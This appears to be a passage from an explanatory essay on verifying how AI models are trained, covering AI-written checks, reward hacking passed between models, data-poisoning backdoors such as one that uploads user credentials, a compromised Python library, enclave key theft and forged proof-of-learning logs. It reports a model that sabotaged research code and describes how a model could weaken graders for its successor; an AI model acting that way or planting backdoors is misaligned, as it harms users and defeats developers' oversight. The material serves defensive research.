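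Research does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the amount of code written. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that AI had made Anthropic's AI research and development about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times. But any of the code can contain faults, and if engineers merge eight times as much of it without spending more total time on review, each line gets an eighth of the attention. To keep the number of missed faults from rising, the code would need to be much better, or automated checks would need to catch most of the faults that reviewers no longer see.

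If the same model does those checks, it can miss its own mistakes and pass them on to the next model. For example, a model that misunderstands how to average the loss across ranks may write the wrong formula into the training code, write a test that expects the wrong answer, and approve both in review. The next model is then trained with the faulty system, and it may repeat the mistake if it also learns from code that contains it.

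Reward hacking could also pass from one model to the next. In the 2025 study, a model that had learned to exploit graders tried to sabotage research code. A similar model could weaken the graders it writes for its successor, making it easier for the successor to learn to exploit them. This is an inference, because the study set out to produce a model that hacked and did not use it to train another one.

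### Keeping the checker from setting its own exam

Amazon's *Plumbline*, the validation system that found 61 problems in newly supported models, uses AI agents but restricts what they can decide. An agent chooses the settings and runs the checks. Wen and colleagues fix the rules for passing in each version of the system, so the agent can't loosen a limit to make a result pass. A comparison that the agent can't complete counts as inconclusive, not as a pass.

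*Plumbline*'s outside references also protect against an agent's mistakes. If an agent wrote a wrong loss formula, the formula might pass the agent's own test, but an outside reference that computed the loss from the same outputs would give a different number. The reference would not reveal the mistake if it contained the same one, which could happen if one model wrote both programs.

A second agent rebuilds every finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it. The reviewer also approves the agent's plan and decides on any fix that would change what a check tests. New checks take effect only in the next version, after a person accepts them, and that version rechecks the stored records.

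Human confirmation works better against false alarms than against missed faults, because a reviewer can examine the evidence for a reported problem but never sees a fault that no agent reports. The fixed checks and the plan that the reviewer approves at the start have to protect against missed faults.

### Reliability gained and errors shared

AI checking can make training more reliable because much of the work is tedious. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 428 training failures on one production platform, in which 89.9% required someone to analyse logs by hand. An agent can compare thousands of settings and repeat every check after each software update. Of the 61 problems, 42 have been fixed or reported to the software's maintainers, and Amazon was the first to report eight of them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed real faults, so replacing an AI checker with a person doesn't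 guarantee a better result.

The argument against relying on AI checks is that copies of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all the reviewers miss, and the rest are independent, two reviewers together miss about 5.3% and three miss about 5%. A different model, a person or an exact calculation may help more than another copy, though different models can also miss the same faults if they learned from similar code.

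How much shared errors among models matter depends on the kind of check. They can't change the result when a program compares a restored checkpoint with the saved one bit for bit. But deciding whether a grader rewards honesty or merely a show of caveats takes judgement, and there is no exact answer to compare against. OpenAI's plan to have agents repair faulty environments is therefore more exposed to shared errors than *Plumbline*'s numerical checks. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and that work is more exposed for the same reason.

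Developers can measure some of the overlap in what reviewers miss by planting faults, as *Plumbline* does to test certain checks. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, they should both miss about two of them if their errors are independent. If they both miss 15, the second reviewer catches only five of the 20 faults the first missed. The result applies only to the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

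## Deliberate tampering and proof of how a model was trained

Accidental errors bear no relation to the checks that engineers use to find them. An attacker can study those checks and choose an error that passes. The checksum for matrix multiplication shows how. In the earlier example, the correct product was

[19 22; 43 50]

with column totals of 62 and 72 and row totals of 41 and 93. An attacker who returns

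[20 21; 42 51]

gets all four numbers wrong and every total right. A faulty chip would almost never do this by chance.

The remedy is to choose the check at random after the attacker has committed to a result. Suppose the checker draws the weights 1 and 3 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the first row. The true row gives 19 + 3 × 22 = 85, while the false one gives 20 + 3 × 21 = 83. The checker can compute the correct value, 85, from the two original matrices without multiplying them in full. An attacker who knew the weights in advance could have found a different error that passed. Several of the methods below therefore make the party being checked commit to a result before the checker draws any random values.

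### Poisoned data

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that teach the model an unwanted behaviour. This is called data poisoning. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, it is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests miss it because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned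 documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack aims to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

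For the largest model, the 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 higher than normal, the average loss over the whole run would rise by only 0.000016, too little to notice on the loss curve.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that attackers are limited mainly by how hard it is to get their documents into the training data.

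Later work supports part of the result. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But the attack needed more examples than in the gibberish study, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded. The training loss also did not show how well the backdoor worked. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended within 0.007 of each other in loss, but the backdoor worked on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests.

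*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest agent got 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, and on 92.7% of these prompts it tried at least once to download and run the attacker's program. It never did so on ordinary prompts, and its benchmark scores after pretraining matched those of a clean model.

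However, 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. With a rarer trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4% in a single run. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't seem to apply to this behaviour.

Developers also can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same kind of training barely weakened the backdoor.

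### A compromised library

Training software depends on public libraries, and an attacker who gains control of one can run code on every machine that installs it.

This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a Python library that passes requests to language models from different companies. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds, and obtained the token needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM. According to Integrity360, they released two malicious versions on 24 March, 13 minutes apart. Researchers discovered the attack about an hour later, because a bug made the malicious code keep starting copies of itself until their system crashed.

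PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, blocked the library within hours. By then, any machine that had installed it could have had its passwords, cloud credentials and access keys stolen (Willison, 2026). VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the attackers added the malicious code only to the published packages, not to the project's public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

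These accounts describe stolen credentials rather than altered models, but cloud credentials can give an attacker access to the storage where a developer keeps training data and checkpoints. The attacker could replace a checkpoint while a run is paused, and training would resume from the attacker's weights. Benchmarks might not reveal the change. One of the poisoned models in *SilentCall* chose the right tool call on 88.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 87.7% for a clean model, yet it uploaded credentials on 99.6% of triggered requests.

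### What records, signatures and hashes prove

Recording data provenance means tracking where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how software changed it. If someone later discovers a poisoned website, the developer can find out which training runs used its data. But the record doesn't show that a document is harmless. Filters are of limited help, because the most effective poison in the study by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose that presented the harmful command as routine technical advice.

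A digital signature on a software package proves that someone with the signing key approved those exact bytes. It gives no protection when attackers steal the key or take over the system that signs. Reproducible builds are a stronger defence in such cases, because several parties independently compile the same source code and compare the results bit for bit. The LiteLLM packages would have failed this comparison, because they contained code that the source did not. The method doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source.

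Developers can record a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a kind of checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. A matching hash proves that the checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer recorded it, provided the attacker couldn't change the record too. It doesn't prove that the weights were correct when the hash was recorded. Hashing is fast enough for regular use. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds.

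### Hardware that attests to its code

None of these defences shows which program a machine ran. Many server chips offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area with encrypted memory that is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The chip can hash the code it loads there and sign the hash with a secret key. An outsider who checks the signature learns that a genuine chip loaded that code, as long as the key has stayed secret.

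In October 2025, researchers showed how to steal such keys with an attack called TEE.fail. A small device sits between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers used this traffic to build a dictionary that links encrypted values to the original ones. The device costs less than $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker also needs control of the operating system's core, and the attack takes three minutes.

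The attack also affects AI chips. Nvidia's protected mode relies on a trusted environment on the CPU, so someone with the CPU's key can run a job on an unprotected GPU and still present a valid attestation.

Intel does not consider its protection designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents machines in a guarded datacenter and mainly fears remote attackers. But it leaves a serious gap when a developer wants to prove something to an outsider, because the developer owns the machines, controls their software and can open the case.

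### Proof-of-learning and how to fake it

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a stated recipe really produced a given set of weights. The regulator could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a cheaper method. The developer keeps a log of intermediate weights, the batches used between them and the settings. The verifier picks some entries and repeats only those parts. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, a log is valid if for every entry

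d(θ_(i+1), g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

Here θ_i is the logged set of weights, x_i the data, g the training procedure and d a measure of distance. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences.

The 2021 analysis found that working backwards from the final weights to the true path takes at least as much work as training. But a cheat needs only a path that passes the test. Suppose someone steals a finished model whose weights are 100 away from a random starting point, and ε is 0.1. The thief draws a straight line between the two, logs 1,000 evenly spaced points and claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats part of the training, the weights barely move, so they end about 0.1 from the next logged point and pass. A verifier would probably question that learning rate, but researchers have since published more convincing forgeries. *Open Problems in Technical AI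 Governance* (2024) concludes that attackers can generate false proofs with little work.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two safeguards. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't choose convenient starting weights later. The verifier also checks whether each logged model does unusually well on the data it has supposedly just seen, since models briefly overfit to recent examples. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. They detect extra, undeclared data less reliably, because the model still overfits to the declared data.

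### Repeating segments chosen at random

*SciCheck* (2026) divides a training run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the developer saves the starting state, the list of batches and the final weights. The system hashes these records in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. The developer publishes that last hash, which commits them to all the records without revealing them. The verifier then selects segments using a random number generated after the hash is published.

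The verifier repeats each chosen segment and measures

‖θ_repeat − θ_claimed‖ / ‖θ_claimed − θ_start‖

Dividing by the distance the segment covered defeats the straight-line forgery. The repeated run would hardly move, so the ratio would be close to 1 no matter how small the steps were.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 20 checks, that chance is 88% if a tenth of the segments are false, but only 2% if one in a thousand is.

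Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that needs little enough computation to check many more steps. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats 1% of the updates during training. If an attacker secretly added poisoned text to 250 separate updates, the system would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of them. Putting all the poison into one update would reduce that chance to 1%, but it would probably weaken the attack, since Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them.

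The largest model in these tests had 2.02 billion weights, and training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. The system's main weakness is the program that signs the records, which runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour or alter it unnoticed. TEE.fail is a reason for caution about such assumptions, although disguised code, rather than a chip, protects this program.

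Repeating a segment tests only whether the declared computation produces the declared weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes this from a second claim, that nobody could feasibly have made up the declaration without doing the training. The verifier also needs the data and the weights, which developers usually want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating the segment in a datacenter that both sides trust.

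### Why rounding gets in the way

An honest verifier rarely reproduces the developer's numbers exactly, because different chips and kernels add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces some of the differences to details of Nvidia's matrix units that the company doesn't specify, such as how they round and the order in which they add.

The verifier can accept small differences up to a limit, but that limit has to be above the noise floor, and an attacker can hide any change smaller than the limit. Short segments help because rounding differences have less time to grow.

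Another approach is to round intermediate results so that tiny differences disappear. If one chip computes 2.3401 and another 2.3399, both round to 2.34. But 2.3451 rounds to 2.35 and 2.3449 rounds to 2.34, so rounding alone can't guarantee a match.

Arun and colleagues prevent the difference with a library, RepOps, that performs the additions in the same order on every type of GPU. Large matrix multiplications take up to 30% longer with RepOps, and training a Llama model with 1 billion weights takes about 60% longer.

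### Finding the first operation that differs

If training is exactly repeatable, a verifier can settle a dispute between two trainers without repeating even one full step. In *Verde*, a client gives the same job to at least two companies and accepts the result if their final hashes match. If the hashes differ, a referee, who may be the client using an ordinary computer, looks for the point where the two runs first differed.

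Suppose the run has 8,000 steps. Both companies send hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. That leaves 400 steps, which the companies repeat while saving 20 new checkpoints. Another round leaves 20 steps, and a third leaves one. Each company's extra work is less than 6% of the run.

The companies then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, for which the companies reported the same inputs but different outputs. The referee computes that operation, and any company that reported a different output is wrong.

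This guarantees the right answer if at least one company is honest. If all of them collude, or use the same compromised library, their hashes match and no dispute arises. The job also has to run at least twice, which for a model like Trinity Large would mean spending roughly another 20 million dollars and giving a second company the recipe and data.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof requires no honest second trainer and reveals neither the weights nor the data. The developer turns every arithmetic operation into an equation, commits to all the values and proves that the equations hold. The verifier tests the equations at random points, much as random weights exposed the false matrix at the start, so a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

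The difficulty is that these proofs take so much computation to produce. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives that network's size as 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 139,000 steps, as many as Trinity Large needed, would take almost four years, even though the network is one 40,000th the size of Trinity Large. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a simpler network, also with 10 million weights, so the time depends strongly on the network and the type of proof.

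Liang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving a different claim. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves what loss the model reaches on it. This shows that the model performs as claimed, however it was trained. The proof would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor included the trigger in the test text.

| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | Largest model in the cost tests |
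|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | random training steps | up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion weights |
| Arun and colleagues | the first operation on which two trainers differ | 2 to 10 times the total computation | 1 billion weights |
| *zkDL* | every training step | under 1 second per step | 10 million weights |
| Liang and colleagues | the finished model's loss | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion weights |

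### A proven run of a bad recipe

All methods for checking training compare a run with the program and data the developer declared. If the 250 poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, a correct replay also trains on them and confirms the result, and a cryptographic proof of the run would still be valid.

Proof that a run followed its declared code also doesn't reveal mistakes in that code. If Trinity Large's developers had declared the code that set the z-loss penalty to zero, a verifier could have proved that the run followed it exactly without learning that the designers wanted a different value. SmolLM3's repeated seeds would also have passed verification, because the verifier would have generated the same flawed starting weights.

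Proof of execution can show an outsider that the developer ran the declared program, but the outsider still has to judge whether that program was worth running. The proof therefore can't replace small-scale tests of the recipe or comparisons with independent code.
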